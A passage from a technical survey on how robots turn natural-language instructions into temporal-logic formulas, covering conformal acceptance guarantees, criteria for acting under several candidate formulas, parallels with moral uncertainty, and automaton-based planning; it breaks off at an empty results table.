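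- **Self-consistency.** The model translates the instruction five times, and the score is 1 minus the largest group's share. If four of the five are equivalent, the score is 0.2.
- **Back-translation.** GPT-5.2 puts the formula back into English. GPT-5.4 then compares the result with the original instruction and rates the match on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating.

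In one example, under the instruction, whenever a first condition held, a second had to hold throughout the period from 3 to 12 time units later. The translation attached the interval to the wrong "always", so it checked the rule only between times 3 and 12. The ratings were 95, 70, 40 and 68 out of 100. These give a back-translation score of about 0.32, and the method withheld the formula.

Back-translation is useful because agreement among samples is weak evidence on its own. When the samples for an STL instruction agreed, the translation was still wrong 37.5% of the time, so a belief of 1 should have been about 0.63. Some of these "errors" may be legitimate readings, since 114 of the benchmark's instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) also found requirements with several plausible formulas that aren't equivalent. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic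 Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by listing two correct formulas for some sentences. For instance, "Every agent can prevent a breach" may refer to one breach that they can all prevent or to a different breach for each agent.

Aruta and colleagues also found that the strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges of translations, because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases. If GPT-5.4 has the same fault, Wang and colleagues' method will withhold more good translations than necessary. Its guarantee will still hold, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the score.

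### The threshold and its guarantee

The designer chooses a risk budget α, which is the largest acceptable probability that a new instruction leads to a formula that is both wrong and accepted. The method scores *n* past instructions whose correct formulas are known. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong translations *L* that score at or below the threshold, and it chooses the highest threshold for which

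(*L* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the new instruction, which might also be an error. Suppose a household has a record of 19 instructions with these scores:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among them (*L*) | (*L* + 1)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 13 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 8 | 0.45 |

With a budget of 10%, the threshold is 0.10, and the robot acts on about half of its instructions. With a budget of 4%, no threshold qualifies and the robot withholds everything. The smallest feasible budget is (*L*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *L*₀ is the number of errors among the translations with the lowest score. Even if there are none, the smallest feasible budget with 19 instructions is 5%, and a budget of 1% requires at least 99 instructions.

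Tied scores make this worse. Self-consistency with five samples can take only five values, and many translations tie at 0. If 12 of the 19 tied at 0 and three of those were wrong, the smallest feasible budget would be 4/20 = 20%. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect with 600 STL instructions. The smallest feasible budget was 27% with self-consistency alone, but adding back-translation broke the ties and lowered it to 4.8%.

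They tested the method on STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlapping". The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the method rates a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The error rates are ranges over three difficulty levels.

| Logic | Wrong translations | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, back-translation | AUROC, both | Accepted with a 10% budget |
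|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 42–55% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 34.7% |
| LTL | 50–65% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0% |
| SpaTiaL | 4–31% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 88.9% |

The choice of translator probably explains much of the difference between the logics. A small model trained for the task translated instructions into SpaTiaL, while GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, translated them into STL and LTL. When Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the method accepted some of the longer LTL formulas but still withheld all the shortest ones, which were wrong most often.

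The 10% error budget is a share of all instructions, including those the robot declines. With STL, the robot accepted 34.7% of instructions, so up to 29% (0.10/0.347) of the accepted formulas could be wrong. A household would probably expect a lower error rate among the instructions its robot accepts. The overall error rate was 48%, so accepting translations at random would have reached the budget at 21% acceptance. A score that perfectly separated correct translations from wrong ones would have allowed 62%.

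### Asking for help along the way

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, set a target for the share of instructions that the robot translates correctly. Their method builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step it asks GPT-4o for the next piece ten times and keeps every suggestion that appears often enough. If only one remains, it goes into the formula. If several remain, the method asks a second model, DeepSeek v3, the same question and keeps only the suggestions that appear often enough for both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

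The cut-off for "frequent enough" comes from calibration instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, Sundarsingh and colleagues find the step at which the correct piece is least frequent for either model. They set the cut-off low enough that the correct piece meets it at every step in the desired share of instructions. The guarantee also requires the user to choose correctly when asked.

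| Target | Correct | Instructions needing the user | The same without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

Taking GPT-4o's most frequent suggestion at every step, with no help, gave 87.4%. SCP-NL2TL needs no user and can check any translator's output, but it can meet its budget by doing nothing. ConformalNL2LTL has to produce correct formulas to meet its target, so it needs someone to answer its questions. *ClarifySTL* (2026) also works with the user to clarify the requirements.

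### When the calibration no longer fits

Both guarantees assume that new instructions come from the same pool as the calibration instructions. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on delivery tasks and then tested instructions about sending messages, greeting people and exploring. Accuracy fell to between 79.5% and 84.5%, but the method asked the user about at most 6% of the instructions, so it often made mistakes without detecting any uncertainty.

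Wang and colleagues add a filter that rejects instructions worded too differently from earlier ones. The filter helped in most of their tests. But when they set the threshold on the hardest STL instructions and applied it to those of medium difficulty, 15.1% of instructions led to accepted errors, with or without the filter, exceeding the 10% limit. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the same experiment, two of the three thresholds exceeded the limit even on instructions of the difficulty they were set for.

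No filter on wording can detect a new user who means something different by the same words. In one instruction, Sundarsingh and colleagues tell a robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass. This could mean that the delivery can start at any time, or that it has to wait until the robot reaches street 4. They counted the first reading as correct and the second as an error. They warn that performance may suffer if the person who supplied the calibration formulas reads such sentences differently from the person who later uses the robot. If a family buys a robot calibrated by its previous owners, the guarantee may no longer apply, even if the family's instructions are worded like the ones used for calibration.

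### What the robot loses by keeping one formula

Both methods give the planner a single formula or none. In Fushimi and colleagues' example, a robot that keeps only the more probable reading may cut through A to reach B. If their figures are right, there is a 0.32 chance that the speaker wanted it to avoid A. Going around A satisfies both readings and might add only a few seconds, but a robot that has discarded the second reading has no reason to take the detour.

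Withholding a translation can be just as wasteful. If the translations of the candle sentence were divided among three readings, SCP-NL2TL might well withhold a translation, even though a robot could satisfy all three readings by putting down the plate, then the bowl, and never going near the candle.

A robot that discards a reading also can't use later evidence for it. Suppose the speaker twice demonstrates the trip to B by walking around A, and each demonstration doubles the odds of the stricter reading, as in the earlier example of the size principle. The probability of that reading would rise from 0.32 to about 0.65. A robot that had kept only the looser formula would learn nothing from the demonstrations, because both walks satisfy that formula too.

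## What it means to satisfy several candidate formulas at once

A robot that keeps every candidate formula has to judge traces that satisfy some of them and violate others. To do this it needs a satisfaction criterion, a rule that scores a trace against its whole belief over the formulas. Shah and colleagues define four such criteria, and robots with the same belief but different criteria can do opposite things.

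### Four ways to score a trace

All four criteria give a trace +1 for satisfying a formula and −1 for violating it. They differ in which formulas they count and how much weight each one gets:

- Most likely: the score on the single most probable formula. The robot ignores the rest.
- Maximum coverage: the sum of the scores on all the candidates. Probabilities play no part.
- Expected satisfaction: the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the formula's probability. Shah and colleagues call this "minimum regret".
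- Chance constrained: the designer sets a limit δ on the probability of failure. The robot keeps the most probable formulas, adding them in order until their total probability is at least 1 − δ. It then computes the same weighted sum over the formulas it has kept.

If the plate-first formula has a probability of 0.3 and the bowl formula 0.7, the scores are:

| Criterion | Plate, then bowl | Bowl, then plate | Plate only |
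|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Expected satisfaction | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Putting the plate down first has no drawback and covers the 30% chance that the order matters. But neither the "most likely" criterion nor the chance-constrained criterion with a limit of 0.3 gives the robot a reason to do it, because both drop the plate-first formula. When Shah and colleagues tried the "most likely" criterion on a real table, the robot often broke an ordering rule that the most likely formula left out.

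They recommend expected satisfaction for formulas inferred from demonstrations, and maximum coverage for formulas from different experts. They suggest the other two to save computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

### Compatible and conflicting candidates

Shah and colleagues compared the criteria in a small simulated world where an agent starts in the centre and can move from anywhere to any of four corners. Every candidate formula forbids the same corner. We can call the other three A, B and C.

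In one test, the agent had to visit A (probability 0.4), B (0.25) or C (0.35), and none of the formulas ruled out visiting the other two. The trained agents behaved as follows:

| Criterion | Corners always visited | Minimum probability of satisfying the intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | A | 0.40 |
| Maximum coverage | A, B and C | 1 |
| Expected satisfaction | A, B and C | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | A and C | 0.75 |

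The chance-constrained agent dropped B because A and C together have a probability of 0.75, above the required 0.7. It sometimes went to B, but only by accident.

In another test, the candidates conflicted. The agent had to visit A and never C (0.15), visit B and never C (0.05), or visit C (0.8). The published paper prints the formulas for A and B identically, evidently by mistake, but Shah and Shah (2019), in *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, a poster on the same work, give them separate goals. No trace satisfies all three formulas, so the agent has to choose:

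| Criterion | Visit A and B, avoid C | Visit C |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | −1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | 1 | −1 |
| Expected satisfaction | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | −0.65 | 0.65 |

The agent trained for maximum coverage visited A and B and stayed away from C. It satisfied two of the three formulas, but there was only a 20% chance that one of those two was the intended one. The agent trained for expected satisfaction always ended at C.

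Maximum coverage makes more sense for the example that opens an earlier workshop paper, *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* by Shah and Shah. A driver on a narrow country road may be unable to obey every traffic rule, and should then obey as many as possible. But all the traffic rules are in force at once, so the driver faces a conflict between norms, not uncertainty about which rule the lawmakers meant. A belief that exactly one formula is right does not describe this conflict.

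### Expected satisfaction is not minimax regret

Let *q* be the total probability of the formulas that a trace satisfies. Because the belief assumes that people meant exactly one formula on the list, *q* is also the probability that the trace satisfies the intended formula. The formulas it satisfies add *q* to the score and the others subtract 1 − *q*:

expected satisfaction = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

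The trace with the highest expected satisfaction is therefore the one most likely to satisfy the intended formula. In the table-setting example, putting the bowl down first has *q* = 0.7 and a score of 0.4. If actions can fail, the same equation gives a policy's average score, and *q* then accounts for both uncertainty about the formula and the chance that an action fails.

The name "minimum regret" can mislead, because regret usually means how much worse a plan turned out than the best plan in hindsight. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines regret this way for a robot that knows its LTL task but only part of its map. A common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. For instance, *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026) takes the largest regret over all the environments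 that fit what the robots know.

Suppose the robot could satisfy any one of the candidate formulas if it knew which was intended. The best score in hindsight is then 1, so the robot's regret is 0 if it satisfies the intended formula and 2 if it does not. The average regret is 2(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is largest, so maximising expected satisfaction minimises *average* regret.

Minimax regret does not use the probabilities. In the conflicting test, every trace violates at least one candidate, so every trace has a largest regret of 2 and the rule ranks them all equally. If the agent may randomise, it minimises its largest regret by tossing a fair coin between visiting C and visiting A and B. It then has an even chance of satisfying whichever formula people meant, and its largest regret falls to 1. An agent that maximises expected satisfaction always goes to C and succeeds with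 probability 0.8.

### The risk limit is not a guarantee

Shah and colleagues describe δ as the maximum probability of failure, but a chance-constrained agent can fail more often than that. In the conflicting test with δ = 0.1, the agent has to keep formulas whose probabilities total at least 0.9. It keeps the formula for C (0.8) and the one for A (0.15), which total 0.95. It can't satisfy both, so it visits C, whose formula is more probable. It then satisfies the intended formula with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, which is twice δ.

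No trace could have met the limit in this case, since 0.8 is the best available. An agent that treated the limit as binding would report this to its designer, but the chance-constrained agent goes to C.

Under this criterion, the agent can also exceed a failure limit that it could have met. Suppose δ is 0.4 and the candidates are "visit A and no other corner" (0.40), "visit B" (0.31) and "visit C" (0.29). The agent keeps the formulas for A and B because their probabilities total 0.71, which is above the required 0.6. These formulas conflict, so it visits only A and fails with probability 0.6. If it had visited B and C instead, it would have failed with probability 0.4, which is within the limit.

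The limit holds if the agent can satisfy all the formulas it keeps and its actions don't fail. Otherwise the designer has to calculate *q* for the finished plan. Shah and colleagues recommend the criterion mainly for shortening the list, and it does this well if the discarded formulas are improbable.

### Splitting a formula in two

The same rule can appear on a robot's list more than once. Suppose the robot gives 0.6 to the bowl formula, F *Bowl*, and 0.4 to G ¬*Bowl*, "the bowl never reaches the table". F *Bowl* is equivalent to ¬G ¬*Bowl*, so the list could instead contain both spellings with a probability of 0.3 each. Nothing about the household has changed, but some of the robots now behave differently:

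| Criterion | One formula with 0.6 | Two spellings with 0.3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | bowl | no bowl |
| Maximum coverage | tie | bowl |
| Expected satisfaction | bowl | bowl |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | bowl | bowl |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | bowl | no bowl |

Under the most likely criterion, the robot now follows the rival, which has probability 0.4. Maximum coverage counts spellings, so the tie now breaks in favour of the bowl. If the list had two spellings of the rival instead, the robot would leave the bowl out. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained robot keeps the rival and one spelling of F *Bowl*, which together reach 0.7, and it follows the rival because 0.4 is greater than 0.3. Expected satisfaction doesn't change, because the two spellings of F *Bowl* still add up to 0.6.

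Expected satisfaction passes this test only if the split doesn't change the belief. If the designer gives every formula on the list the same prior, adding a second spelling raises the bowl's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and the criterion can't correct that.

Merging equivalent formulas, as methods for translating instructions do when they group translations by meaning, doesn't help when formulas are only *nearly* equivalent. Suppose a robot is 60% sure that the household wants a plate under the bowl, and 40% sure that it wants the bowl and no plate. The 60% is split evenly between two rules, "plate first" and "never a bowl on the bare table", which differ only if someone takes the plate away. Each rule then gets 30%, so the no-plate formula is the most likely one, and a robot that follows it will leave the plate in the cupboard despite being 60% sure that the household wants one. Methods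 that infer formulas from demonstrations often produce such near-duplicates, for example two formulas that differ only by a clause about forks.

Maximum coverage is easier to defend when each formula comes from a different expert. Two identical formulas then represent two people who agree, and it may be right to count both. Shah and colleagues recommend the criterion for this situation, which is closer to voting than to uncertainty about what one person meant.

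### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem called moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral principles are true. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the moral theory you find most probable, which corresponds to the "most likely" criterion.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object to My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on the moral theory one finds most probable, with an example in which a theory is split in two. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. Both versions still require her to kill, but the theory that forbids killing is now her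 favourite, so under the same rule she should not kill.

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. Similarly, a robot would merge formulas that agree on every trace that could happen in its kitchen. But if a guest might take a plate away once a year, the two rules about plates have to stay separate.

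MacAskill and colleagues argue that this principle leaves people following theories they hardly believe. In their example, Tracy assigns a 2% probability to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 versions favour the more equal of two distributions, but under the principle Tracy should choose the less equal one, because utilitarianism is her favourite theory.

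Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The second is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. This rule, known as My Favourite Option, can lead people through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. Gustafsson adds that any bias the method has against theories with arbitrary details may be justified, because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

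Expected satisfaction adds up the probabilities of the candidate formulas that a robot's trace satisfies. Because it groups the formulas separately for each trace, the designer doesn't need to decide once and for all which formulas are versions of the same rule.

In the same paper, Gustafsson gives up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories, and you know that news will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on your favourite theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the bold option whichever theory the news favours. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the news will favour it, so the expected value of your plan on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both theories,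 so your plan is worse on both.

A robot that follows its most likely formula can reject a plan that is more likely to satisfy the intended one. Suppose it has two equally probable formulas, and a conversation tomorrow will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. The robot can then either satisfy one formula of its choice for certain, or try a plan that has a 90% chance of satisfying both and a 10% chance of satisfying neither. If it follows the more likely formula, it has a 60% chance of satisfying the intended one. If it maximizes expected satisfaction, it chooses the plan for both, which raises that chance to 90%.

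MacAskill and colleagues defend a different rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness. A theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the theory supports it. For each option, you multiply these degrees by the theories' probabilities and add the results, then choose the option with the highest total. Expected satisfaction is a special case in which a formula gives +1 to traces that satisfy it and −1 to all others. If the robot's actions never fail and it could satisfy each candidate individually, expected satisfaction also agrees with My Favourite Option, because both then choose the trace with the highest *q*.

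One argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Someone may be unsure whether chickens count as persons without knowing whether the doubt is about chickens' experiences or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if the right choice depended on which it was. Philosophers such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, they hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and your beliefs about ordinary facts, not on your moral beliefs. But what a household meant by an instruction is an ordinary fact, so even they could accept that a robot should weigh its candidate formulas by probability.

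### How bad is a violation?

Expected satisfaction treats all violations as equally bad. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that the household wants peanut sauce with dinner, and 5% sure that it bans peanuts because of a child's allergy. Serving the sauce scores 0.9 and leaving it out scores −0.9. The scores would be the same if the reason for the possible ban were that the sauce clashes with the tablecloth.

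The danger arises only if the 95% formula requires peanut sauce. If it only *allowed* the sauce, leaving it out would satisfy both formulas, and a robot that maximised expected satisfaction would do so. When the candidate formulas don't conflict, this criterion can make a robot too cautious. The robot might wait an hour for a clean plate because of an ordering rule that has a 1% probability of being intended, since the score does not include the household's hunger. Discounting later rewards would limit the wait, but by an amount unrelated to hunger.

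Yes-or-no scoring also rules out compromises. Suppose a robot must set a doorbell's volume. There is a 50% chance that the rule is "at most 3", because a baby is asleep, and a 50% chance that it is "at least 5", because a grandfather is hard of hearing. A volume of 4 violates both rules, so it gets the lowest possible score. But if the harm equals the square of the distance by which the volume misses the correct rule, a volume of 4 has an expected harm of 1, while 3 and 5 each have an expected harm of 2. MacAskill and colleagues argue against My Favourite Theory with a similar case, where the best choice is slightly wrong on every theory the person finds plausible. Some temporal logics measure how far a trace is from satisfying a formula, which would help with the doorbell, but the designer would still have to specify how much harm a miss of a given distance does.

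Gustafsson's main reply to the objection from stakes is that there is no common scale for the sizes of wrongs under different moral theories. For example, total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people, and any exchange rate between their units seems arbitrary. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues further that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

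Designers of household robots are in a better position, because most of the harms fall on the same few people. They can compare an allergic reaction with a dinner without sauce, whichever rule was intended. Other comparisons are harder, such as between an insult to a guest and a broken heirloom.

Scoring every formula +1 or −1 still makes the comparison, because it sets an exchange rate between formulas. This is close to the philosopher Ted Lockhart's proposal to treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. A later proposal equalises the variance of each theory's values over all possible options. If we apply this to formulas and treat all traces as equally likely, a formula that only 1% of traces satisfy gets about five times the weight of one that half of them satisfy. Neither method's weights depend on the child's allergy.

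### Thresholds, samples and expected costs

The agents in Oldenburg and Tan's game do have a cost for each violation, which they are meant to weight by the probability that the norm is in force. Their candidates are not rivals, since several norms can be in force at once. In practice, the agents don't calculate this expected violation cost but use one of two simpler rules:

- Thresholding: comply with every norm whose probability is at least some fixed value (0.95 in their experiments) and ignore the rest.
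- Sampling: draw a random set of norms from the belief, comply with those for 10 or 15 steps, then draw again.

Suppose the robot gains 1 unit of value by breaking a norm. The peanut ban is 5% likely to be real, and breaking it would reduce value by 100 units if it is. A rule about folding napkins is 97% likely to be real, but breaking it would reduce value by only 0.5 units.

| Rule for acting | Peanut ban (5%, cost 100) | Napkin rule (97%, cost 0.5) |
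|---|---|---|
| Expected violation cost | complies, since 5 is more than 1 | breaks it, since 0.485 is less than 1 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | breaks it | complies |
| Sampling | complies in 5% of draws | complies in 97% of draws |

If the allergy is real, a robot that samples once an evening will still serve peanuts on 19 evenings out of 20. Under the expected-cost rule, the robot complies whenever the norm's probability exceeds the gain from breaking it divided by the cost, so the threshold depends on the stakes. For the peanuts the threshold is 1/100, so the robot would comply even if the norm's probability were only 2%.

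Oldenburg and Tan suggest that thresholding may suit norms that carry a large penalty when broken. A low threshold does suit such norms, but 0.95 is very high for them. It did little harm in their game, where the penalty for breaking a prohibition only equals the value of an apple. If we subtract the small penalty for the action itself (0.01) and ignore later rewards, an agent should leave the apple only if it is at least 99% sure of the norm.

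Moral theologians in the seventeenth century disagreed about the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. A robot with a threshold of 0.95 is more permissive than the Jesuits, since it may do something even when it assigns a 90% probability to the act being forbidden.

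A fixed threshold also fails the splitting test. Suppose the robot is 96% sure that the household bans peanuts, but can't tell whether the rule is "no peanuts" or "no nuts of any kind" and gives each 48%. Neither rule reaches the 95% threshold, so the robot serves peanuts. Small probabilities that the robot ignores one at a time can also add up. If ten possible norms each have an independent 4% probability, the chance that at least one is in force is about 34%.

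Oldenburg and Tan chose thresholding and sampling to avoid averaging over all 2⁶⁸ possible sets of norms. But the costs in their model are additive, so an act's expected cost is the sum of each broken norm's probability times its cost, which has at most 68 terms. Obligations are harder, because the agent has to work towards them over many steps before a deadline.

Sampling worked badly for obligations in their experiments. In one experiment, older agents "died" and newcomers had to learn the norms from those who remained. The agents drew new norms every 10 steps, and an agent on its way to clean the river gave up if its next draw didn't include that duty. Newcomers therefore saw fewer examples of the duty, and the group eventually forgot all the obligations it had started with. If a duty takes 20 steps, a robot that is 80% sure of it would include it in two draws in a row only 64% of the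 time.

The advantage of sampling is that agents try things out. In another experiment, three learners that began without norms came to share some by trying them out, although many were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Experimenting is much less attractive for the peanut ban, because the robot learns little about whether the ban exists if it serves no peanuts one evening, and serving them is a dangerous way to find out.

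Minimizing expected cost may lead a robot to break a rule that it is almost certain the household has, as the napkin rule illustrates, because it allows a violation whenever the alternatives have a higher expected cost. The designer can raise the cost of every violation to reflect the loss of trust, but must then assign trust a numerical value.

If the penalty for breaking a norm is large enough, that norm can outweigh everything the robot is sure of, even if its probability is one in a million. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits it from ordinary expected value theory. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the problem to how such rules assign values to options. Makins would value an option by how much the person would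 want it if a theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory gives it. A designer could likewise set the penalty for breaking a norm by how much the household would mind the violation if the norm were real, regardless of how severe the norm sounds.

The designer could also cap the costs, which limits how much an improbable norm can matter. But if the cap is no higher than the cost of one death, the robot will treat a 1% risk of killing the whole family as no worse than a 1% risk of killing one person.

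## Computing a plan from a belief over formulas

A satisfaction criterion scores a finished trace, but a robot has to choose its actions before the trace is finished. Shah and colleagues therefore translate the belief and the criterion into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. The translation has to give the robot a memory of what has happened so far, like the four-stage memory for the plate-first formula. An operation called progression builds this memory automatically.

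### Progression

Progression takes a formula and the propositions that are true now, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Its rules come from Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*. As Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, write them out:

- A proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on its present value.
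- "Not" and "and" stay where they are, and the rules apply to the parts they connect.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes "ψ progressed, or both φ progressed and φ U ψ".

Since F φ is short for "true U φ", it becomes "φ progressed, or F φ". At the first step, the plate-first formula has four possible results:

| On the table | F *Bowl* becomes | ¬*Bowl* U *Plate* becomes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
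| nothing | F *Bowl* | ¬*Bowl* U *Plate* | the whole formula |
| plate | F *Bowl* | true | F *Bowl* |
| bowl | true | false | false |
| both | true | true | true |

The last column contains the four stages of the memory. Applying the rules again at each step moves the robot from one stage to the next. The stages and the moves between them form the formula's automaton.

Including the remaining formula in the state makes the reward Markovian again. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the best policy using only the current environment state and the remaining formula earns as much reward as the best policy using the whole history. Their agent receives a new formula in each episode and always knows what it is. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) uses a modern version of progression for the same kind of agent.

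### One automaton for two formulas

A robot with a belief has to track what remains of every candidate. In a kitchen version of Shah and colleagues' example, the candidates are the plate-first formula (0.3) and the bowl formula (0.7), each with G ¬*NearCandle* added. The first automaton then has four states and the second has three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. Only five of them can occur:

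| What has happened | Left of the plate-first formula | Left of the bowl formula | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | everything | bowl, no candle | – |
| plate | bowl, no candle | bowl, no candle | – |
| plate, then bowl | no candle | no candle | 1.0 |
| bowl first | false | no candle | 0.4 |
| arm near the candle | false | false | −1.0 |

The rewards are the expected-satisfaction scores. The other seven combinations are impossible. For instance, the robot can't satisfy the plate-first formula and violate the bowl formula, because every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

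When the plate-first formula becomes "false", the robot has violated it, but the probability that the household meant it is still 0.3, because the automaton tracks what the robot has done and contains no new information about the household.

The translation changes the task in two small ways. Shah and colleagues count a formula as satisfied once only its "always" part is left, because no finite trace can confirm that the robot will never go near the candle. They also end the episode once every candidate formula has been decided under this rule. A robot that knocks over the candle after setting the table is therefore not penalized, even if the household meant it to stay away from the candle from now on.

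The second change affects robots that never finish. The criterion gives −1 to a trace that satisfies no candidate, but the automaton gives 0 until every candidate is decided. Suppose a bowl belongs on exactly one of three shelves and the robot considers them equally likely. Putting the bowl on any shelf has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, while doing nothing gives 0, so the best policy is to leave the bowl in the sink. The designer can prevent this by setting a deadline after which unfinished formulas count as violated.

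### How large the automaton gets

In the worst case, the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of candidates. F *Bowl* and F *PlantsWatered* have two states each, and all four combinations can occur because the two jobs are independent. Ten such jobs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. According to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), even a single formula can have a deterministic automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, meaning 2 to a power that itself grows exponentially.

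Candidates inferred from the same demonstrations usually share most of their clauses, so one event changes many of them in the same way. Shah and colleagues take advantage of this by listing only the combinations that can occur. Their algorithm starts from the initial combination, applies progression for every possible set of true propositions, adds any new combinations, and repeats until no more appear.

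A designer can add another candidate formula later without starting again. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes how to do this for a related logic, by building an automaton for the new formula and adding it to the existing model.

The last step combines the automaton with the environment, so that each state of the final MDP consists of a physical situation and the part of each candidate formula still to be satisfied. Only the environment's transitions are random, for example when the robot fails to grasp a plate. But Taheri and Aksaray's drone has an uncertain map, so the automaton's transitions have probabilities too.

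### Learning from one experience many times

Shah and colleagues' robot learns a policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. For every state and action, it keeps an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Adding the automaton multiplies the number of estimates, but the robot can use one attempt to update many of them. Suppose the plate and the bowl are on the table and the robot tries to add a spoon. Its chance of success doesn't depend on which dish came first, so after one attempt the robot can calculate what would have happened to the remaining formulas under either history and update both estimates. It can do the same for every state of the automaton.

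Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences in *Reward Machines* (2020). In their example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office. An ordinary learner that wanders into the office without coffee learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With counterfactual experiences, it also learns how to reach the office once it has some. They proved that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

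### Setting the table

Shah and colleagues tested the whole method on the dinner table with eight pieces, using a belief they had inferred from 30 human demonstrations. Of the available beliefs, this one was the most uncertain about the true specification. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. Their average similarity to the true specification was 85%.

In the planning problem, the robot chose which piece to place next. The problem left out the centrepiece, so the only propositions were whether each of the eight pieces was in its place, which gives 2⁸ = 256 physical states. The automaton for all 25 formulas had 3,025 states, so the complete problem had 3,025 × 256 = 774,400 states. Most of these can't occur, because pieces stay where the robot puts them. For example, the plate can't be on the table while "eventually the plate" is still unsatisfied.

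Because the formulas were related, combining them took far fewer states than combining unrelated ones would have. The automaton for the most probable formula had 193 states, and 25 unrelated automata of that size would have about 10⁵⁷ combinations. The count of 193 is consistent with a formula that orders just one pair of pieces. The pair would have three permitted situations (neither piece, the first, or both), the other six pieces would have 2⁶ = 64, and one more state would represent failure, which makes 3 × 64 + 1 = 193. The true specification orders three pieces and would need only 4 × 32 + 1 = 129 states.

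Shah and colleagues trained two agents to maximize expected satisfaction, one with counterfactual updates and one without. They ran 50 tests after every training episode and repeated the comparison ten times. The agent with counterfactual updates learned faster, and its results varied less between repetitions.

They also trained agents for three other criteria, then ran each policy 20 times on a UR-10 robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. A violation is a run that broke the true specification.

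| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Violations, robot | Distinct orders, robot | Violations, simulation | Distinct orders, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
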